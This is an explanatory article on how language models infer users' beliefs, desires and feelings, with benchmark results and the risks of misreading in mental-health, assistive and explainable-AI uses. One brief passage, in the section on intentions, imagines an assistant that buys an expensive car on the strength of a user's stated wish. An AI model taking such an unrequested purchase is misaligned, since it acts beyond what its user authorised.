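# Language models that infer what users believe, want and feel: uses in therapy, assistive technology and explainable AI, and the harm done by misreading

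## What does it mean for a language model to infer a person's mental state?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remark about the temperature of a room, which can be an indirect request to close the window. Most listeners understand the request. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do something similar with text. A mental-state inference is a model's estimate of what a writer believes, wants, intends or feels, and a few sentences can be enough to produce one. Developers now use these inferences in mental health support, in tools for disabled people and in software that explains the decisions of other AI systems. A wrong inference in these settings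 can leave a suicidal person without help, or attribute to someone who cannot speak a message they did not intend.

### Where the idea comes from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because the individual can use them to predict what others will do.

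Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were too high, outside the bars or behind a box. The trainer paused each video and left Sarah with two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem, in which the man had to lift cement blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices as evidence that she attributed a purpose to the man (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them). They admitted that this experiment could not rule out a simpler explanation, that Sarah was completing a familiar sequence of events without attributing anything to anyone. Researchers now have much the same argument about language models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans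 and large language models*, describe a field divided over whether the models' successes on theory-of-mind stories reflect real inference about minds or shallow rules of thumb.

Psychologists studying this question in children needed a test that a child could not pass just by knowing the facts, so they developed the false-belief test. In a typical version, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer. While Jill is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. The child is asked where Jill will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, because Jill still thinks the toy is there. Younger children consistently answer "the cupboard", where the toy really is. Children all over the world later switch to the right answer, typically in the preschool years.

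The test depends on Jill's belief being false. If she had seen the toy move, a child who tracked only the toy would have given the same answer as a child who tracked her beliefs, so the experimenter could not have told the two children apart.

Users of AI systems are often in Jill's position. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how assistants handle mistaken requests, describes a programmer who sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that a software package is not installed, and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment on the same computer, so reinstalling it will fix nothing. To help, the assistant has to distinguish what the programmer believes from how the machine is set up.

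### Beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a desire is what a person wants. A belief can be false, whereas a desire can be unmet but not false. Everyday explanations of behaviour combine the two. We see a woman rummaging in her purse and suppose that she wants her phone and thinks it is in there. Neither the desire nor the belief would explain the rummaging on its own.

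An intention is more than a desire. The philosopher Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people build on when they decide what else to do. Many desires never become part of a plan. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, imagines a user who tells an AI assistant how badly they want an expensive new car. An assistant that mistakes the desire for an intention might buy the car, even though the user had hoped to open a savings account. The distinction matters far more in a conversation about suicide, where wishing to be dead and planning to kill oneself call for different responses.

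Feelings such as fear, grief or relief pose an added difficulty because people hide them. Researchers gave preschoolers in North America and Europe a graded series of tasks. The easiest was to understand that two people can want different things, and the hardest was to understand that someone can feel one way and look another. Understanding that someone can hold a false belief was the second hardest. A chatbot that works only from text is at a disadvantage in detecting hidden feelings because it can't see a person's face or hear their tone of voice.

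*Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, by Beaudoin and colleagues (2020), sorts theory-of-mind abilities into seven categories, adding knowledge, perception and the understanding of non-literal speech to the four above. A person or a program can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single score for "theory of mind" doesn't show which abilities are strong and which are weak.

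### Where the inference sits in a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program controlled by a very large number of numerical settings. Training adjusts those settings until the program predicts text well, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers requests. People often explain one another's motives in writing, so a program that predicts their writing well has to reproduce much of that reasoning, or at least its results.

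In an ordinary chat, the inference stays implicit. For example, a user writes that their father's funeral is tomorrow and asks for help with an email to their manager, and the model gives a short, gentle reply. The conversation contains no recorded estimate of the user's grief, so an outsider can only guess from the reply what the model inferred.

A designer can instead make the model write out its inference before it answers. *UserHarness* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to record what each person has observed, believes and wants. The prompt's rules are that someone who sees a change updates their belief, someone who doesn't see it keeps the old one, and people act on what they believe, even if it is false. The designer can then read the estimate and catch mistakes, but the final reply may not follow from it.

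The inference can also come from a separate program. For example, a classifier might score every message to a chatbot for suicide risk, and any score above a threshold would bring up a helpline number. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, ToMnet, a neural network that learns to model the mental states of other agents from a small number of observed actions. Operators can measure a separate classifier's errors and adjust its threshold, which is hard to do with an estimate that is only implicit in a reply.

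*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that people who disagree about whether a language model "really" understands minds are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether the model gives the same answers as people, and others whether it computes them the same way. For example, a program could multiply correctly by looking up every product in a table, and whether it has "learned to multiply" depends on which question you ask. For a patient or the user of a speech aid, the important questions are how accurate the inference is and what the system does with it. The way the model computes its answer still affects accuracy, because a shortcut that works on familiar wording may fail on unfamiliar wording.

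### Inference as updating

Bayesian accounts are so far the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about mental states, according to *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026). They start with a model of how mental states cause actions, then use it to infer which states best explain a given action.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with cartoon maps of a campus that up to two food trucks visit each day. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far parking spot, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen people who watched this inferred both a desire and a false belief from his walk. They judged that he most wanted Mexican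 food, although no Mexican truck was on campus, and that he had expected to find it in the far spot.

The researchers' model reached the same judgement. For a single action it works as follows:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the person's desires, S the situation and P what the person perceives. B₀ and B₁ are the person's beliefs before and after perceiving it, and B stands for both. Read from right to left, the right-hand side multiplies how plausible the starting beliefs, desires and situation were, how likely the person was to perceive what they did, how likely they were to revise their beliefs as they did, and how likely someone with those beliefs and desires was to act as they did. The model also allows for people who sometimes choose badly, so one odd action shifts its estimate but doesn't determine it.

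With a single hidden state the arithmetic fits on one line. Suppose that 10% of users who tell a chatbot "I'm fine" are hiding distress. This starting figure is the prior. The chatbot asks a follow-up question and the user curtly refuses to say more. Suppose also that such a refusal has a probability of 0.6 if the user is hiding distress and 0.2 if not. These two figures are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of distress given the refusal:

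P(distress | refusal) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are hiding distress, and 60 of them refuse to go on. Of the other 900, 180 also refuse. People hiding distress therefore account for 60 of the 240 refusals, or 25%. A refusal is evidence of hidden distress, since it raises the probability from 10% to 25%, but the user is still more likely not to be hiding distress.

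The answer depends heavily on the prior, so the same words can justify quite different conclusions in different products. If only 2% of users were hiding distress, as might be true for a homework helper, the same refusal would raise the probability to about 6%. On a service where 40% were, it would raise it to 67%. In the original example, a second refusal would raise the probability from 25% to 50% if it were independent evidence. It probably counts for less, because someone who is naturally terse is likely to be terse both times.

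The posterior doesn't determine what to do either. A 25% chance of hidden distress is enough to justify asking one more kind question, which has almost no downside, but not calling an ambulance.

Language models do not necessarily do calculations like this when they reply. Ruan and colleagues also write the user's belief as a posterior, but only as a conceptual description. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) made the calculation explicit. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, list 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each of the diner's moves would be under each hypothesis, and they updated the probabilities of the hypotheses after every move. In one scenario, the diner headed for a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and settled for Chinese. The combined method gave 48.4%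 probability to the correct order of preferences. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly, and 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step first. GPT-4o was evidently much better at supplying the hypotheses and likelihoods than at combining them unaided.

### Five ways to fail

A misreading is any mismatch between the mental state that a system attributes to a person, or acts on, and the state the person is in. It can happen in five ways:

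1. Missing a state: a user with suicidal thoughts writes "I'm fine", and the chatbot wishes them a pleasant evening.
2. Imagining a state: a user writes that a comedy "absolutely killed me", and the chatbot replies with a crisis line.
3. Getting the content wrong: a novelist asks for a "more serious" scene, meaning a more tragic one, and gets more formal prose.
4. Being too sure: the evidence supports a 25% chance of distress, and the chatbot tells the user, "I can see that you're hurting."
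5. Reading correctly but not acting on it: an assistant can state that the programmer wrongly believes a package is missing, and reinstalls the package anyway.

Lowering the threshold for inferring a mental state reduces missed states but increases false alarms (the usual name for imagined ones). In the example of 1,000 users, a chatbot that treated every curt refusal as distress would miss 40 of the 100 people who were hiding it and raise 180 false alarms. If it ignored refusals, it would miss all 100 but raise no false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

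Errors of content are harder to notice. The novelist's request is adapted from *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026), which attributes the misunderstanding to a word that the user and assistant share but understand differently. On most revisions, both senses of "serious" lead to similar edits, so the user assumes the assistant has understood. The difference shows only when the two senses would lead to different edits, and until then the assistant has no internal signal that anything is wrong.

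Psychologists classify human errors along similar lines. In the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, people watch a 15-minute film about four characters spending an evening together and answer 45 multiple-choice questions about what the characters think, feel and intend. According to *Cognitive Correlates of Different Mentalizing Abilities*, each question has three wrong answers: one attributes an overly complex mental state, one attributes an overly simple one, and one attributes none at all. The answers don't show how sure the person was, but clinicians use the term hyper-mentalisation for an error that includes overconfidence. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes it as reading motives and emotional depth into ambiguous behaviour, with high confidence and little evidence.

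Film quizzes also don't test how a person uses a correct reading. *MuSeToM* (2026) separates predicting mental states from applied inference, which is using an inferred state to choose a reply or an action, because a system can predict mental states well and still adapt poorly to the person it is responding to.

### Three fields of use

In mental health support, chatbots estimate what a user feels and believes to decide whether to comfort them, challenge them or respond urgently. Clinicians most fear that a chatbot will fail to detect a user's mental state, especially suicidal intent.

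Assistive technology covers speech aids that guess what a person with little or no speech wants to say, tools that interpret other people's messages for autistic users, and robots that help around the home. *MindHelper* (2026) describes two tasks for such a robot: helping someone who holds a false belief about their surroundings, and finishing a job whose goal the person never stated.

Explainable AI aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. It needs theory of mind because a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) illustrates this with Mary, who is explaining a wet floor in a shared house. She tells Bob, who knows about the hole in the roof, that it rained, and she tells Tom, who knows about the rain, that the roof has a hole. If she is wrong about what either of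 them knows, her explanation may leave him as puzzled as before.

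## How accurately do current models infer mental states?

Accuracy depends on what the model has to infer and how the answer can be checked. In stories where the facts determine what each character believes, the best models of 2026 are usually right, although they make more mistakes than human readers when characters come and go during a conversation. There is less evidence on how well models infer real people's feelings, and most of it comes from older models. In one study the models did at least as well as people, but in another the best model picked the writer's own word for a feeling only about a third of the time.

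### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed theory-of-mind tests that psychologists use with children, although nobody had trained them for the task. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this opened the debate over whether theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning from text. GPT-4 later solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a broader set of tests by Strachan and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other non-literal speech.

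Ullman (2023) changed small details of the stories. In one classic version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed the bag contained chocolate.

These results are compatible because a model can pass the standard story every time if it has learned that the character in such stories is always wrong. Only a changed story can expose this shortcut. Models might also have memorised the tests. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) checked for this and found that some models reproduced stories from ToMi, a widely used collection of false-belief questions. Researchers have since moved towards newly written stories, longer conversations and games.

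### Keeping track of who knows what

FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses transcripts of small talk among several people. Typically someone leaves, misses some news and comes back. The model reads the whole transcript and then has to say what a particular person believes about the news, which participants could answer a question about it, and who has access to it.

On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers all of these questions correctly. The questions all depend on who was there when the news came out, so a reader who has understood that should get them all right. Kim and colleagues used the term "illusory" theory of mind for a mixture of right and wrong answers. The measure heavily penalizes occasional slips. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each of five questions right would pass only 59% of the time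 (0.9⁵).

GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3 out of 100. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Graduate students scored 87.5 on the original test. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the rerun covered 174 of the 870 question sets and used a language model to grade the answers, whereas the original used simpler text matching. But the change of grader probably doesn't explain most of the 55-point rise.

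Models still make errors in both directions, crediting people with too much knowledge or too little. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard Josue's story about volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation only afterwards. GPT-5.5 tended to be too cautious. In another conversation, it failed to credit a participant called Cash with knowing something that others had discussed in front of him, apparently because he had not commented on it. Models also did much better when choosing between two versions of one person's belief than when listing everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on both tasks, which suggests that they use a single understanding of the conversation to answer every question.

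Some of the test items are flawed. In one, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good as the key's. Flawed items therefore account for part of the gap between 67.4 and a perfect score, although they presumably lowered the students' scores too.

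In the newest study, *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three large commercial models and three smaller Qwen3.5 models on two tasks. In the first, people move objects around a simulated house and send each other messages, and the model has to work out where each person thinks each object is. In the second, five people share their calendars, and some later receive an update that the others don't. The model has to reconstruct what each person believes about everyone's calendar, and an answer counts as correct only if all 80 entries are right.

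| Model | Household beliefs correct | Household beliefs correct when told what each person had learned | Calendar beliefs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.9% | 97.0% |

Claude had the lowest household score of the three models and the highest calendar score, so a good result on one kind of belief tracking doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In the household test, it gave the true state of the objects 99.0% of the time, and most of its errors were in working out who had learned what. It got 35.7% of beliefs wrong when the person had received no new evidence and should have kept the same belief, but only 7.6% when the person's belief should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with error rates of 4.4% when the belief should have stayed the same and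 15.9% when it should have changed.

Small models are far worse at inferring beliefs. Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, described the state of the house almost as well as the large models (93.1%) but got only 49.3% of people's beliefs right. A developer who chooses a small model to save money or keep data on the user's device may lose much of this ability without noticing, because the model still describes the situation well. Even a model that infers a belief correctly may not reply sensibly, and *BASIS* and a related test called SimpleToM examine whether it does.

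### Changed wording

Ullman's altered stories are now on the internet, so models may have learned the answers. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote fourteen new stories, two for each of seven kinds of alteration. They tested four reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, and Claude with its reasoning turned off.

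In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label on it. He then reads the label, "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, saying the label would override his memory of what he had just put in. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer. Overall, it scored 7 of 14 points without reasoning and 10 with it. The other reasoning models, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, scored between 9 and 9.5.

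De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of thinking about minds. The shoe box example supports this, since Claude needed only a hint. Fourteen stories are too few for the exact scores to mean much, but the direction of the results is consistent with FANToM, where a single mistake is enough to fail.

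Almost every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Adu would see as soon as he came back that the flower was no longer on the chest. Claude identified the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This looks much like GPT-3.5's mistake with the transparent bag. De Haan and colleagues instead suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Either way, the model confidently gave a wrong answer because the story resembled a familiar one.

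A single verb can also change a model's answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose internal settings are public, most of them much smaller than commercial chatbots. They used twelve stories in sixteen versions each. In half of the versions, the main character sees an object move and so has a true belief about where it is. In the other half, the character is away when it moves. The last sentence begins either "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". The researchers measured which location each model assigned a higher probability as the next word.

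When 41 language models were tested on what a character believes about an object that has been moved, the best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. The average model scored 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Only 14 of the models reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to the character when the sentence contained "thinks".

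Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran the same stories on 17 models and found that the verb "thinks" made the models more accurate when John's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. They attribute this to ordinary usage. If we know that Bo went to the store, we usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks" instead hints that Alex may be wrong. The models seem to have learned to treat "thinks" as a sign of a false belief, even where the story contradicts it. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would make them look better than they are.

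In these experiments, training for reasoning strengthened the effect of "thinks". This seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. The advantage of reasoning models may come from the written reasoning, in which case a product that turns it off to reply faster would lose the benefit. The verb could also matter in everyday use. If someone writes "my sister thinks I'm angry with her", the sister may be right, but a model with this bias would be more likely to treat her as mistaken.

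### Is there a consistent theory behind the answers?

People who understand why someone crosses a room for an orange can usually also understand why someone waits an hour for a film. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for GPT-4o, using two imaginary worlds with the same logical structure.

In the first world, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and he may like or dislike each fruit. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Across all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and contents, its predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that considers Jason's beliefs, his desires and how far he has to walk.

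The second world is a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The wait replaces the walk and the genres replace the fruit, so every case has an exact counterpart in the first world. A system with one general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action should give matching answers in both. GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do had a correlation of 0.48 between the two worlds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. When it inferred mental states from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

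The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o's inferences matched its predictions within a single world. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes apples will walk to the basket. Often the two didn't match. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's predictions in the first world may be coherent, but they conclude that its social skill doesn't come from a consistent theory of mind, or from an abstract one that would carry over from one kind of situation to another.

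This matters because a good score in one kind of situation would then be weak evidence of how a model will do in another. A model might follow a user's beliefs well but misjudge what they want. However, the study tested only a May 2024 version of one model. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly but left open whether later ones might develop a theory of mind. Models have since improved greatly on FANToM, but this doesn't show that they have developed one, because FANToM tests only whether they can track who knows what.

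### Games against other players

Games test whether a model can use what it infers about other players. In the board game Decrypto, one player gives clues to secret words that a teammate must decode while an opponent listens in. Good clues depend on judging what each listener knows. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that language models did worse on important measures of play than both people and simple programs that only compare word meanings. They also built two classic psychology experiments into the game. The reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these experiments than older models, and showed gaps like those seen in children under five.

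GPT-5 did much better in the economic games of Sohail and colleagues, who compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people. One game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters replacing the names of the moves so that models couldn't rely on patterns learned from the familiar version. The opponents were computer programs of three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not model the player, and the most sophisticated accounted for what the player expected it to do. People adapted well to the simplest program but not to the most sophisticated one, and their scores fell slightly as the opponents improved. GPT-5 adapted to all three, outscored people against each, and did best against the most sophisticated.

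In the other game, the player is an employee who chooses on each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned 0.533 points per round, not significantly different from the 0.545 that people earned. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, but when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 0.556, which was also level with people. This suggests that GPT-4.1 could anticipate the employer but didn't do so unless the prompt required it. The prediction step also raised the earnings of Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so higher earnings don't prove that a model infers mental states better.

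The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. They tested different models, since GPT-5 came out after the first Decrypto results, and their tasks require different skills. A rock-paper-scissors player can learn an opponent's strategy from 40 rounds of wins and losses, whereas a Decrypto player has to imagine how somebody with different information will interpret a word. Talking to a distressed stranger is closer to Decrypto in this respect. In addition, the opponents in the economic games were algorithms that followed fixed rules, although the human participants believed they were playing against a person.

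### What people say they feel

Models do very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests. But the tests are scored against an answer key, so a high score shows that a model agrees with the people who wrote the test, not that it can tell what a particular person is feeling.

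Researchers test how well an observer infers a person's feelings by comparing the inference with what the person reports having felt. Psychologists call the closeness of this match empathic accuracy. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) used videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only the transcripts. The 127 human participants, all students, either read the same transcripts or watched the videos, which included facial expressions and tone of voice. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

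The result is striking because faces and voices seem so important to us. Oded and colleagues infer that the words alone carry enough information for an accurate judgement and that people may not make full use of it. But the storytellers were trying to communicate how they had felt, whereas someone who plays down their distress to a chatbot puts much less of it into words.

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that models did much worse in *Fluent but Unfeeling*. They collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, with phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion, then hid the emotion word and had 14 models guess it. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer has just been given a film role, which suggests "happy" or "excited", but has no acting experience, is terrible at memorising lines and fears that the director will find out.

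GPT-4o, the best of the chatbot models, guessed the exact emotion word 31% of the time, or 36% when given four similar posts as examples. Exact matching is a harsh test because the posts contain 251 different emotion words, some of them as close in meaning as "thankful" and "grateful". The researchers therefore also scored each word on eight basic emotions, such as fear and joy, plus positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o matched the writer on all ten in 39% of cases, or 44% with examples. Telling the models to think step by step did not help GPT-4o and made most of the others worse, although it had helped with Jake's shoe box. Working through the facts helps when they determine the answer, but it may help less when the answer depends on how one person reacted to them.

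Models wrongly guessed a few words too often, such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", where people had written "disheartened", "restless" or "panicked". They also tended to understate feelings, guessing "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". In a conversation about someone's mental health, misjudging the intensity of a feeling could matter more than choosing the wrong word for it.

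Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the writer disagreed even about the basic emotions. Three experts on emotion read each post and chose the word that fitted better, without knowing which word came from the model and which from the writer. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89. They judged both equally good in 5 and split three ways in the other 22. All three experts agreed on only 36% of the posts.

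The study has no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 31%, and other people might not have guessed the words much better, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o misunderstood two people out of three. RoBERTa, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, did as well as GPT-4o did when given no examples, probably because its designers trained it to fill in hidden words. The experts' votes show that a guess can be more convincing than the truth. A therapist reading a transcript might well approve of the model's interpretation even though the client felt something else.

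### Why users are harder to read than characters

In a false-belief story like Jill's, the narrator's account is reliable, and any careful reader can confirm what Jill thinks. The model also usually has all the information it needs. In FANToM, for example, it reads the whole conversation, including what happened while someone was out of the room, whereas a chatbot has only what its user chooses to type.

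Some users hide what they feel, and even a perfect model could only estimate the probability that someone who writes "I'm fine" is distressed. The studies of real feelings largely leave out people who hide them. They include the Reddit posts because the writers stated an emotion outright, and the people in the videos had agreed to tell emotional stories on camera. A model could therefore score well in these studies and still miss most of the distress that people conceal.

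Some users don't know what they feel, or feel several things at once. Their self-reports are the best available standard for judging a model's answers, but a writer who chooses "sad" might have chosen "tired" an hour later. Even a very good model will therefore sometimes be wrong if it commits to one word. The same is true for social episodes that have more than one reasonable interpretation. In these cases, it is more useful to know whether the model's confidence is justified than whether its first guess was right, but none of these studies of feelings reports how well confidence matched accuracy.

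A model's accuracy can also depend on language and culture. Chan and colleagues translated stories and dialogues from three English tests, including ToMi and FANToM, into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and had people check and correct the translations. They tested ten models, including DeepSeek R1, on the resulting 15,115 questions. The models understood all five languages well, but their accuracy on mental states varied from one language to another. In one ToMi story, for example, they answered a factual question correctly in every language, but their answers to the question about a character's belief differed.

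These models date from early 2025, and the problem may have shrunk since. Yin and colleagues wrote their calendar task in Chinese, and Claude Opus 5.5 got every belief right. But a calendar puzzle has the same solution in any language, and so do most of the translated stories. Chan and colleagues replaced names such as Kailey and Sally with "Person 1" and "Person 2" to remove a source of bias, which made the comparison between languages fairer but also removed a cue to the characters' background. Cultural differences show up elsewhere. One speaker may say "that might be difficult" as a polite refusal and another as an invitation to discuss the difficulty, so a fixed answer key can't be right for both. Researchers would have to ask the writer what such a reply meant, as Oded and colleagues did for emotions, and do so in many more languages and cultures.

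## Does a model that reads the user correctly act on it?

Models often don't act on a correct reading of the user. In several tests, they correctly answer a question about what someone knows or believes, then make predictions, judgments or recommendations that don't take that answer into account.

A question such as "Does the programmer think the package is missing?" makes the task easier because it directs the model to the programmer's belief. In an ordinary conversation, the programmer just asks for the package to be reinstalled, and the model has to realize unprompted that the programmer wrongly thinks it is missing and that reinstalling it would be pointless. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether models apply what they infer.

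### Predicting what someone will do

The first clear demonstration came from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about her:

1. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the can or report the mould? (Pay.)
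3. She pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The models had trouble with the other two questions, even though anyone who gets the first one right should find them easy. The scores of five of the 21 models show this.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
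| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3%, so it wasn't guessing. It consistently judged people like Mary as if they knew what the narrator knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, including GPT-4o, and no version got a score above 30%. This suggests that the low score wasn't only due to the word "reasonable", which a model could apply to the outcome (buying mouldy crisps is bad for anyone) instead of the person's decision.

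Asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped only a little. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but it did not consider how the neighbour could know about the snake.

Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question worked much better. It raised GPT-4o's score on predicting what people would do from 49.5% to 82.8%, and its score on judging whether they had acted reasonably from 15.3% to 42.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9% and 84.1%.

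Newer models have replaced all of these, but the pattern has lasted, at least in small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same stories to Llama-3.1-8B, which recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time and predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up. It also depends on the test, since Saxena and colleagues found much smaller gaps on two other collections of stories, and in one case a model was better at applying mental states than at recognising them.

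*SimpleToM* uses artificial stories, while *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and picks out what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels and knows, and how far they trust the other person. In the other, it sees only a description of those states and chooses which of four continuations follows from them. One is what the speakers said next, and GPT-4o wrote the other three to look similar.

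GPT-5 scored about 95% on the first task but 16% on the second, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of the 14 models did about as badly on the second task. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring about 98% on the first and 83% on the second.

The second task is solvable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 sample items right. But a second expert got only 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro on those items, and the people who checked the questions disagreed so often that the researchers discarded almost half of them. GPT-5 scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so something must have drawn it to the wrong options. These were continuations invented by GPT-4o, and they may follow from the description more neatly than what real people said. When the researchers took the wrong options from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5's score on the counselling transcripts rose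 from 15% to 95%, although it may then have been choosing answers by matching topics.

Unlike a model taking this test, a chatbot can always see the conversation. Yadav and colleagues found that scores rose as they restored it, so the 16% score doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 would anticipate a real user's next move. The result shows that a model can choose the right description of a person's state without being able to predict what follows from it.

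### Solving the problem behind the request

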